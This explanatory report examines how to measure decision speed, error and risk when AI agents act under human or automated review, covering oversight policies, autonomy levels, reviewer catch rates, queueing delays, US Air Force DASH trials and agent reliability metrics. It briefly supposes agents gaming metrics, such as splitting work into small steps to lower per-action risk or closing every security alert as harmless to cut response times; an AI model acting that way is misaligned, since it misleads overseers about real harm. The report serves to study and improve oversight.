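# Measuring speed, error and risk in AI agents under human supervision

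## Supervised agents and the claim that autonomy can rise while risk falls

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers. Most organisations that use agents also have a person supervise them, who may approve actions in advance, watch the agent and interrupt it, or check the finished result. This supervision takes time, and the usual reason for it is safety. AI companies now say that their own products avoid this trade-off between speed and safety. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents automated approval as at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) calls OpenAI's equivalent a "safer default".

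Nobody can test the claim that autonomy can rise while risk falls until its terms are defined. The claim has several versions, and some can be true while others are false.

### What counts as an agent

In *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD defines an AI agent as a system that can sense its surroundings and act on them somewhat independently, using tools when a goal requires them. It reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and pursue it over a long period.

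Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, use a broader unit of analysis that includes the model, the harness, the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority. The harness is the software around the model that holds its instructions, memory, tools, credentials and approval gates. Changing the harness can change what an agent achieves even when the model stays the same, so a test result applies to all four parts together.

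Zhu and Cai point out that people call a system "more agentic" after four different changes: a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer-lived task, or access to a more consequential environment. The distinction matters for any before-and-after comparison. Suppose a company ships a better model and removes half its approval prompts in the same week, and incidents then fall. The better model may have caused the fall, while removing the prompts slightly increased incidents.

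### Where the person stands

Human oversight is a person's power to approve, watch, interrupt, correct or undo what an agent does. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. This requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to the annotated *Article 14* on the AI Act Documents site.

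A supervisor can have these powers without reducing harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, include results in their definition of oversight, judging it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a thousand approvals have no value as oversight if the supervisor would not have stopped a bad action.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify a human supervisor's role by how it affects what the agent does. Approval before an action is a "gate", because the agent can't act without it. Watching with the power to interrupt is a "switch", because the agent carries on unless the person steps in. A mandatory sign-off is still a gate even when it has become routine. Review after the event can only change what the agent does next time, although the reviewer may be able to repair some of the damage.

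A person is watching an agent, rather than reviewing its work later, if they can act before the output takes effect, however long the delay. If a bank holds a day's agent decisions until someone has checked the batch, that person is watching, because they can still stop any of them. Reading a log of payments sent an hour ago is later review, because it is too late to stop them.

One person can hold several of these positions towards the same machine. The automated car that Baum and Laux describe has no single level of autonomy, because it needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene.

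People can also set limits before the agent starts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. Approving each item would use up the time she hoped to save, but if she only skimmed the totals, she would miss much of what she cares about. The paper proposes that she write down rules, constraints and conditions for escalation, then inspect what happened and revise them. An oversight policy is the part of these instructions that determines which actions or results go to a person, and when. Most products that advertise more autonomy have changed this policy.

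In a hospital, a senior radiologist might audit colleagues' AI-assisted diagnoses. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person approving a coding agent's actions is usually the user, who also wants the job finished. Because the overseers differ, results from one setting may not carry over to the other.

### Autonomy and capability

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person deciding or approving, and capability is how well it can do the work. The two often rise together, since people delegate more to systems that perform better, but developers can set them separately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats autonomy as a design decision and defines five levels by the role left to the user. In its running example, an agent with the same model and tools receives the same request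 for a research report at every level.

At the first level, the user is an operator who plans the work and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or completes lines of code. At the second, she is a collaborator who shares the planning with the agent, keeps some tasks for herself and can take over the agent's part at any moment. At the third, she is a consultant. The agent leads, asks for her preferences and expertise, and accepts comments, but she may no longer be able to take over the work directly. At the fourth, she is an approver, and the agent contacts her only when it gets stuck or needs a password or approval for a consequential action. At the fifth, she is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

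The word "approver" can mislead, because it names level four of five, where the agent rarely seeks approval. The essay treats an agent that must consult its user before each action as having low autonomy, however capable it is. *Recursive Governance* (2026) likewise puts approval of every action at the bottom of a five-point scale, and the OECD scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) labels a system that proceeds only if a human approves "low-action autonomy". So "a human approves the agent's actions" can describe an agent near the bottom of the range or near the top, depending on how many actions need approval.

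Measuring autonomy apart from capability is harder than defining it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, scores the code that runs an agent for its impact and the oversight it allows, without running any tasks. The Knight essay instead suggests an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first tries a set of tasks alone and evaluators then add human involvement step by step until it passes a chosen success threshold. The least involvement that suffices determines the agent's level. But a stronger model will need less help, so switching to one would raise an agent's level even if its developers changed nothing about when it consults people. The test measures how much autonomy an agent could use, which is useful to know but depends partly on capability.

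### Three versions of the claim

The precise claim is that, with the same model, tasks and environment, an oversight policy that sends fewer actions to a person both shortens end-to-end decision time and lowers risk. End-to-end decision time is the time from a case arriving to a final decision. Risk, for now, means how often harm occurs, weighted by how bad it is.

There is some reason to believe the claim. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to them. Users might therefore make better decisions if they received fewer requests. The Knight essay adds that when material is too complex for users to follow, their interventions may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. But it also notes that simple errors can compound over many steps when nobody intervenes. Measurements are needed to tell which effect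 is larger, and the answer probably differs between kinds of work.

Products also tend to move most approvals from the user to an automated reviewer, which in Zhu and Cai's terms is part of the harness. Evidence about this change therefore doesn't show the effect of removing the user's approvals without adding a reviewer.

"Lowers risk" has at least three meanings, and an invented example shows how they can lead to different conclusions. In March, a software team approves every action its agent takes. The agent completes 100 tasks at 50 actions each, and one action in 10,000 does harm. In April, the team reviews only selected actions, and the harm rate halves to one action in 20,000. The agent no longer waits for approval, and it now takes 80 actions per task and completes 400 tasks.

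Risk per action has fallen by half, but risk per completed task has fallen only from 0.005 expected harmful actions to 0.004. Total expected harm over the month has more than tripled, from 0.5 harmful actions to 1.6. If the agent had taken 120 actions per task in April, risk per task would have risen too, to 0.006. A press release could call the new policy twice as safe and cite the accurate per-action figure as support.

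Risk per action is the easiest of the three measures to improve artificially. An agent that splits the same job into a larger number of small, harmless steps lowers its risk per action without preventing any harm. Rates per action also hide harm that builds up slowly. Baum and colleagues warn that streams of small actions can have severe combined consequences, even though the stakes of each action may be low. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that in systems of several agents, the steps can add up to something that no single agent has the power to do.

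Total harm is also hard to estimate because the harm rate may change as volume grows. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) assumes in its model that the chance of a failure does not depend on the level of automation, but allows that higher decision volumes may bring out additional kinds of failure. Multiplying the harm rate from a small trial by the volume of a full roll-out could therefore underestimate total harm.

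Higher total risk alone is not a reason to reject the change. The team completed 300 more tasks, and if people would otherwise have done them, those people would have made mistakes too. Risk per task is the natural figure for someone choosing a setting for one job, but total risk matters more to an insurer or to customers whose data the agent handles.

All three versions assume that the mix of actions stays the same. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* ranks actions by how reversible they are. On that measure alone, it rates a fully autonomous agent that can only read data as lower risk than one that drafts wire transfers for one-click approval. A company could raise autonomy and lower risk by giving its agents more reading and fewer transfers. That may be a sensible policy, but the company could not tell from the result whether human approval of transfers is worth having.

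### Safer than what?

An arrangement can be called safer only in comparison with another. Four baselines are common: people doing the work alone, an agent whose every step a person approves, an agent whose work a person reviews selectively, and an agent working alone.

The claim that autonomy can rise while risk falls should be judged against the arrangement a buyer already uses, which for many buyers will be an agent with every step approved. In a hypothetical case, harmful outcomes per 1,000 tasks are 8 for people alone, 5 for an agent with every step approved, 6 for an agent with selected review and 12 for an agent alone. A vendor of selected review could truthfully say that its product is safer than human work and safer than an unsupervised agent, but customers who switched to it from full approval would take on more risk.

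Each comparator needs to be described in some detail. "Every step approved" might mean approval by a trained reviewer with time to read or by a tired developer. Anthropic's comparator is an average user clicking through prompts. That is a fair choice for a product whose users do this, but a bank with a dedicated review desk would learn little from it. OpenAI's users previously had two options, frequent manual approval and a full-access mode that removes the approval step. It is much easier to be safer than full access than to be safer than manual approval.

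Human work without agents is often the hardest baseline to obtain. Organisations seldom record their staff's errors as thoroughly as software logs an agent's actions, and agents now do some work that nobody did before.

### Counting what a reviewer catches

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task in which the overseer looks for signs that something is wrong and intervenes once the evidence seems strong enough. The overseer can err by missing a bad action or by stopping a good one. The invented counts below describe a reviewer, human or automated, who checks 1,000 proposed actions.

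| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer allows it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous action | 15 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Acceptable action | 45 (false positives) | 935 (true negatives) | 980 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means only that the reviewer raised an alarm. The base rate is the share of all actions that are dangerous, 20 of 1,000 or 2%. Recall, called the catch rate for a reviewer of agents, is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops, 15 of 20 or 75%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 15 of 60 or 25%. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer flags, 45 of 980 or 4.6%.

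Overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure here because this reviewer is right 95% of the time, while one who approved everything without reading it would be right 98% of the time and catch nothing.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or twice their product divided by their sum. In this example it is 0.375. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a reviewer cannot get a high F1 by stopping everything. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, and few people would consider an unnecessary prompt as bad as a deleted production database.

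Precision, and therefore F1, also depends on the base rate. Suppose the same reviewer, with the same catch rate and false alarm rate, checks 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. There are still 15 correct alarms, but now about 458 false ones, so precision drops to about 3% even though the reviewer is no worse. Precision on a test set with a high proportion of dangerous actions therefore does not predict precision in ordinary use, where such actions are usually much rarer.

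Small counts also make estimates of recall uncertain. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that, over many repeated samples, would include the true value about 95% of the time. When 15 of 20 dangerous actions are caught, Wilson's standard method gives an interval for recall from 53% to 89%. With 150 of 200, the estimate is still 75%, but the interval narrows to between 69% and 80%. It narrows because the sample contains more dangerous actions, and adding harmless ones would not have the same effect.

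A narrow interval does not show what caused a difference between two arrangements. Developers who choose to give an agent more autonomy may be more experienced than those who do not, or may do so only on projects where little can go wrong, and either would make autonomy look safe. Randomly assigning oversight policies to people or tasks balances experience, caution and difficulty across the groups on average, along with any differences that nobody recorded.

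## Measuring decision speed

When a person supervises an agent, end-to-end decision time has four parts: the agent's run time, the wait for a reviewer, the review itself, and rework if the decision is wrong. For example, an insurer's agent might draft a decision on a claim in two minutes. The draft then waits three hours for a reviewer, who spends five minutes reading it. Doubling the agent's speed would save one minute out of 187. If one decision in ten is wrong and takes an hour to correct, rework adds an average of six minutes per claim, three times the agent's run time.

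Ordinary records often don't separate these parts. In software, a developer or agent proposes a code change as a "pull request", which someone then merges into the project or closes. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of coding agents at a fintech startup, reports the time from opening a pull request to its first approval by someone other than its author, and the time from the last approval to the merge. But people open pull requests before the work is finished, so the first interval includes implementation, waiting and reading. To separate them, the company would also need to log when the work was ready and when the reviewer started reviewing it.

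### Typical cases and slow cases

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) analysed agents' pull requests to public projects on GitHub. Of the merged pull requests, 57.7% were merged within six minutes of opening, so the median was under six minutes. That median mostly describes changes that nobody discussed. Merged pull requests that drew a review or a comment took a median of 2.2 hours. A high percentile, such as the time within which 95% of cases finish, better shows how long the slow cases take. The mean is not a substitute for the median or a high percentile, because a few very long cases can dominate it.

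Agents can also differ more in their slow cases than in their typical ones. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found short and tightly grouped merge times for bug fixes by OpenAI's Codex, but a wider spread and more very slow merges for Copilot and Devin. Some of this difference may come from the projects the agents work on. Russo estimates that differences between projects account for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stay open, after adjusting for the agent and the size of the change.

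A low median time can also come from skipping review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests had a lower median time to merge than people's in every month it covered. Projects that merge some changes without review did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests and 25% of their bug fixes, compared with 8% to 14% of people's changes, depending on the type.

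Leaving out unfinished cases can make decisions look faster than they are. Suppose 100 cases arrive on Monday, and by Friday the team has decided 80 of them. The other 20 are probably harder than average. The median time to decision for all 100 is around the 50th fastest case, but a report that covers only decided cases would give the 40th. The 90th percentile is still unknown, though it must be at least four days. Statisticians handle this with survival analysis, which counts each open case as taking at least as long as it has been open, instead of dropping it.

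This problem was particularly bad in Russo's data. The agents' records stopped on 30 July 2025, less than four hours after the newest pull request opened, but Russo collected the people's records in June 2026. People's slow cases had up to eleven more months to finish and enter the data, which would have made people look slower than agents. To prevent this, Russo applied the same cut-off date to both groups.

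### How long an agent runs

Companies also publish how long their agents work without interruption, as Anthropic does for Claude Code. This figure doesn't measure speed, since a faster agent finishes the same task in a shorter run. It doesn't measure difficulty either. An agent may run for an hour because the task is hard, because it is waiting for slow tests, or because it keeps repeating an approach that doesn't work. Removing approval prompts also lengthens uninterrupted runs, even if nothing else changes.

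People easily confuse run length with the "time horizon" that Kwa and colleagues introduced. An agent with a 50% time horizon of three hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take people three hours, but the agent itself might need ten minutes. Zhu and Cai point out that human completion time is a proxy here for task complexity, not a measure of how long anyone can safely leave the agent unattended.

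### When the reviewer is the bottleneck

Suppose one reviewer handles an average of 30 cases an hour when she is busy. Cases arrive at random, independently of one another. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so most are shorter than average and a few are much longer. She takes cases in order of arrival and works without breaks, and no case leaves the queue before she reviews it. Under these assumptions, a case spends an average of 1/(30 − arrivals per hour) hours in the human stage, including the wait.

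| Arrivals per hour | Share of time she is busy | Mean time in human stage | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 6.9 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 28.5 | 95% | 40 minutes | 28 minutes | 2 hours |

At 28.5 arrivals an hour, the average case waits 38 minutes, although she still spends only two minutes on it. At 30 or more, the backlog keeps growing.

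A faster agent can therefore slow the whole system. Suppose an agent takes 20 minutes per case, the team gives it 15 cases an hour, and the average case takes 24 minutes in total. A new version takes only five minutes per case, so the team gives it 28.5 cases an hour, and the average total time rises to 45 minutes. The team completes almost twice as many cases, which may be worth the delay. If the team had kept to 15 cases an hour, the average would have fallen to nine minutes, so the slowdown comes from the extra volume that the faster agent made possible.

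The spread of review times matters as well as their average. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result from queueing theory in which the mean wait is the product of three factors:

mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean service time

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. The table assumes exponentially distributed review times, for which c² is 1. At 28.5 arrivals an hour, this gives a mean time in the human stage of 40 minutes. The mean would be 21 minutes if every review took exactly two minutes, making c² 0, and 97 minutes if c² were 4.

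Rework is one reason decision times can vary widely. Bartolucci and Vivo model a team that checks AI drafts and later has to repair the errors it missed. In an example with invented numbers, people working alone take exactly ten minutes per case, three cases an hour arrive at random, and the average wait is five minutes. With AI drafts, checking takes four minutes, but one draft in twenty has an error that the check misses and that takes another 80 minutes to repair. Average human time per case falls from ten minutes to eight, yet the average wait triples to about 15 minutes because each repair delays all the cases waiting behind it.

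This result depends on how busy the team already was. At 5.7 cases an hour, people working alone would be close to overload, and the average wait would be 95 minutes. The AI drafts would cut the wait to about 73 minutes, because at this load the time they save matters more than the extra variation. They relieve an overloaded team only if checking and expected repairs together take less human time than doing the work by hand.

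Real reviewers may also check less as the queue grows. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, time spent on one draft delays all the others, so the rational response to congestion is to let more drafts through unchecked and check the rest less thoroughly. A real queue might therefore be shorter than the table predicts.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes instead that an organisation cap its reviewers' hours and send them only as many cases as they can review in that time. The cap protects reviewers from overload, but if demand doubles every year while the cap stays fixed, the share of cases that reach a reviewer must eventually halve every year to keep the backlog from growing without limit. Stable review times under such a cap are uninformative unless that share is also reported.

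### Combining speed with correctness

The simplest measure that combines speed and accuracy is correct decisions per reviewer-minute. A randomised trial on phishing emails used a similar measure, true positives per analyst-minute. Counting correct decisions is better than counting all decisions, but it can still reward haste. Suppose a careful reviewer decides 30 cases an hour and gets 27 right, while a hurried one decides 60 and gets 48 right. The hurried reviewer scores higher, with 0.80 correct decisions per minute compared with 0.45, despite making 12 errors an hour rather than three.

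Whether the hurried reviewer's speed is worthwhile depends on how long errors take to fix. If each error takes ten minutes to fix, both reviewers use three minutes of human time for every case that ends up correct. If each takes 30 minutes, the careful reviewer uses five minutes per case and the hurried reviewer uses seven. Some errors, such as a payment to a fraudster, can't be fixed, so converting them into minutes makes no sense.

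The other useful measure is time to a correct final decision, which includes the time taken to correct any wrong decision. For example, one process might decide in five minutes and be wrong 10% of the time, while another takes 30 minutes and is wrong 1% of the time. If someone finds and corrects each error two days later, the fast process takes nearly five hours on average to reach a correct decision, and the slow one takes about an hour. Their medians are still five and 30 minutes, so comparing only medians would favor the process that is slower on average. Errors that nobody finds are still counted as quick successes, and estimating how many there are requires someone to recheck a random sample of finished cases.

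### Response times in security operations

Security teams have long used two measures of this kind. Mean time to detect is the average time from the start of an intrusion to the moment the team notices it. Mean time to respond is usually measured from detection to containment, although some organisations measure to the first action and others to full recovery. The abbreviation MTTR adds to the confusion, because the R can also stand for repair, recover or resolve.

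Closing cases early distorts the mean time to respond. Suppose a team receives 100 alerts, of which 98 are false alarms that take ten minutes each to close and two are real attacks that take five hours each. If the team averages over all alerts, as a dashboard might, its mean time to respond is about 16 minutes. An agent that closes every alert as harmless after one minute reduces the mean to one minute but leaves both attackers inside the network. If a later alert exposes one of them, the team may open a new case and measure the response time only from that alert.

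Even an agent that makes no mistakes can produce a misleading improvement. If it closes only the 98 false alarms, at one minute each, the mean falls to about seven minutes. This saves the analysts time, but the response to real attacks is no faster than before. A team can avoid most misleading improvements by reporting real incidents separately, keeping the original start time when it reopens a case, and rechecking a sample of the alerts its agent dismissed.

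Mean time to detect leaves out intrusions that nobody has detected, so the average will get worse when a team buys better tools and discovers an attacker who has been in its network for a year.

### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of two-week US Air Force events in Las Vegas. Software teams build tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons. The teams and managers then test the tools in simulated combat. The tools have little autonomy because they recommend options and leave the decision to a person.

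The first round took place in April 2025 with US and Canadian battle managers, four company teams and one military team. According to the official release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the battle managers first worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then faced similar scenarios with new software that recommended possible actions. Average decision time for people and software together fell seven-fold, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Because the new software always came second, practice may account for some of the gain in speed, though probably not most of it.

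In July, six company teams and a military team built tools to choose the best weapon system for a target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports recommendations in under ten seconds and accuracy "on par with human performance". Officials gave very different figures for the speed-up, probably because they were timing different things. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying that the machines were sixteen times faster. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. That is 120 times faster for the batch, or 400 times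 faster per plan.

Claude added that not all of the software's plans were viable, and that they contained subtle errors such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. In one product, about 70% of recommendations were valid, and the Department of War states that a single fix would have raised this above 90%. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. A person who spent one second on each solution would need five minutes per problem. The software ranked its solutions, so a battle manager could look at only the first few, but then the validity of those few matters much more than the total number.

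In the September round, seven teams built tools that drafted whole courses of action for US, Canadian and British operators. Henley (2026) reports in the official release, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that the software took under a minute and people took around 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were 97% "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% for people's. Henley does not say what made a plan valid, how many plans there were, who judged them, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

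A small sample alone would not explain the gap between 48% and 97%. Even if people had produced only 25 plans, 12 of them valid, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 67%. A bigger concern is whether the comparison was fair, since it sets the best of several tools against people in general. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund explained that the organisers had deliberately given operators unfamiliar problems under time pressure, after about 20 pages of briefing documents. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The winning tool's developers had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for it beforehand, and the one-minute figure apparently excludes that work.

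The 2025 results are good evidence that software can draft such plans far faster than people can, even though the organisation that ran the tests also reported them. They are much weaker evidence of how long the whole decision takes. Only the first round's headline figure measures people and software deciding together, while the later ones measure how long the software takes to produce its output, before anyone has checked it. Ohlund said that drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and that none of the September tools was ready for operational use.

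In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions from the 2025 rounds in a single workflow, with Space Force personnel taking part. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain who said the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now complete five or six. This estimate covers the combined workflow, so it is closer to the time that matters, but it comes from one officer, and software developers in a randomised trial misjudged even whether AI had made them faster or slower. *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (DefenseScoop) quotes Ohlund as saying that the data analysis was still "ongoing".

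Another round followed in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that measured each trial in real time, with and without the companies' tools, but gives no decision times or validity scores.

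## Measuring errors when an agent and a person decide together

The DASH validity scores describe the software's plans before a battle manager has accepted, changed or rejected them. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers of AI agents similarly judge success by the speed, accuracy and throughput of the agent's work, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. But the final decision is the one that affects customers and patients. The residual error rate is the share of final decisions that are wrong after human review. It can be well below the agent's own error rate, close to it, or above it.

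### From the agent's errors to the final errors

Suppose an agent decides 1,000 insurance claims and gets 100 of them wrong. The insurer's oversight policy sends 250 claims to a reviewer: 70 of the wrong ones and 180 of the 900 right ones. She corrects 60% of the wrong decisions she sees, which removes 42 errors. She also changes 5% of the right decisions she sees into wrong ones, which adds nine. That leaves 67 wrong decisions, a residual error rate of 6.7%.

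The general formula needs five quantities. The agent's error rate is e. The policy sends a share c of the agent's wrong decisions and a share g of its right decisions to the reviewer. Among the decisions that reach her, her catch rate is d and her false alarm rate is f, where a false alarm means changing a right decision into a wrong one.

The reviewer can correct an error only if the policy sends it to her, and she then catches it with probability d, so she corrects a share cd of the agent's errors. The rest, e(1 − cd) of all decisions, stay wrong. Her false alarms add (1 − e)gf. Together:

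residual error rate = e(1 − cd) + (1 − e)gf

In the example, e = 0.10, c = 0.7, g = 0.2, d = 0.6 and f = 0.05. The agent and reviewer are the same throughout the table, and only the policy changes.

| Policy | Claims reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors added | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0% |
| Review 25% at random | 250 | 15 | 11 | 9.6% |
| Review the selected 25% | 250 | 42 | 9 | 6.7% |
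| Review everything | 1,000 | 60 | 45 | 8.5% |

Both 25% policies take the same amount of the reviewer's time, but random review barely helps because nine in ten of the claims she reads are already right.

Reviewing everything is also worse than reviewing the selected quarter. The 750 unselected claims contain only 30 errors, and if she reviewed them too, she would correct 18 errors and introduce 36 new ones. Review reduces the errors in a group of cases only if the share of wrong cases is above f/(d + f), which is 7.7% for this reviewer. If she reviewed all the work of an agent with a 2% error rate, which is below that threshold, the error rate would rise to 5.7%.

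An organisation can therefore reduce errors by giving an agent more autonomy, but here the whole reduction comes from avoiding false alarms. In some work a false alarm only causes a delay. For example, a developer who refuses a harmless command can allow it a minute later. The last term of the formula then disappears, and full review becomes the best of the four policies, with a residual error rate of 4%. Anyone who argues that less review means fewer errors therefore needs to measure how often reviewers turn right decisions into wrong ones. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases, but studies of reviewers often report only the errors that reviewers caught.

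*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows how much readers can miss when a study doesn't report the false alarm rate. It used AI models as the reviewers and varied how much they saw of the procedure behind a piece of work. When the models saw more of it, they still caught almost all the planted errors, but in one arm of the experiment they rejected 21 percentage points more of the correct work. If the insurance reviewer's false alarm rate rose by that much, from 5% to 26%, and her catch rate stayed the same, the residual error rate under the selective policy would rise from 6.7% to 10.5%, slightly worse than with no review at all.

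### Estimating the five quantities

Both e and c depend on errors among the cases that nobody reviewed, so someone has to check a random sample of those cases. The sample must be large if errors are rare. When the true error rate is q, the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is (1 − q)ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n reaches about 3/q. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends at least this many clean checks before anyone claims that a kind of work needs no review. In its own test, 140 AI-written briefs contained no natural errors, which showed only that the error rate was probably below 2.1%. An organisation that can tolerate one error in a thousand needs about 3,000 clean checks.

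Some policies let the agent decide when to ask a person. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested this with 156 invented scenarios and found that every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. A developer who estimates c by asking the agent which actions on a list need approval will probably overestimate it.

Researchers usually measure the catch rate with seeded errors, which are mistakes they put into the work on purpose. The measured rate can be too high if the seeded errors are easier to spot than natural ones, or too low if they are well hidden. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained seeded defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but for silent defects they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the problem.

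What the reviewer can see also limits the catch rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original mistake typically came about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A person who reads the record could therefore catch many errors that someone who sees only the final answer would miss. But an AI model annotated the runs, and the sample includes no successful ones. Successful runs may contain just as many apparent warnings, in which case a reviewer who acted on them would also raise many false alarms.

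### Twelve measures of reliability

An agent's accuracy determines e but not c. A policy's ability to find the errors depends on whether they follow a pattern or come with some warning. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of this kind of behaviour, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Group | Measure | Calculation |
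|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average standard deviation of cost, time and similar quantities, each divided by its mean |
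| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | Accuracy after changes to data formats and tool interfaces ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
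| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | 1 − average severity of the violations that occur |

Agents with the same accuracy can differ in outcome consistency. For example, two agents may both be right 80% of the time, but one always fails the same 20 tasks out of 100, while the other fails each task on one run in five. The first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A supervisor can learn which tasks the first agent fails and give them to people, but the second agent has no fixed set of tasks that it fails.

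Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that states 80% confidence on every task and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer choose which tasks to check. That requires discrimination, which measures whether the agent is more confident on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong. Random confidence would score 0.5. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

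Rabanser and colleagues average the first three groups into an overall score, using the Brier score to represent predictability. They report safety separately because a good average could hide a rare catastrophe. For safety, they give the two measures in the table and a combined figure based on the probability of a violation multiplied by its severity.

They applied the measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. Each model ran every task five times under identical conditions, and again with reworded instructions, altered data formats and a 20% chance of tool faults.

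Accuracy rose over the period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Models handled broken tools well but often did worse when the same request was reworded. Across runs, they chose similar actions but in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has since updated the results. The update adds GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models, and blocks several ways in which agents could look up GAIA's answers. It also corrects the formula for outcome consistency. The old formula gave zero to any task on which some runs succeeded and others failed, so four successes out of five counted the same as an even split. The trend remained after these changes, and on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor.

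In the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability varies less partly because it includes outcome consistency, which is perfect for an agent that fails every task on every run. The least accurate of the 15 agents has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80. Weak models therefore start with a high score and have less room to improve.

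The results for discrimination are more worrying for anyone who plans to review only some of an agent's work. The most accurate agent in the tracker scores only 0.54, so sending its least confident work to a reviewer would be little better than choosing work at random. Its Brier score of 0.81 is worse than the 0.84 that an equally accurate agent would have scored by stating 80% confidence every time. Experts in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) faced a similar problem when they played a question-answering game with AI agents. The teams did better than people or AI alone, but the agents' confidence was close to useless when the person and the agent disagreed.

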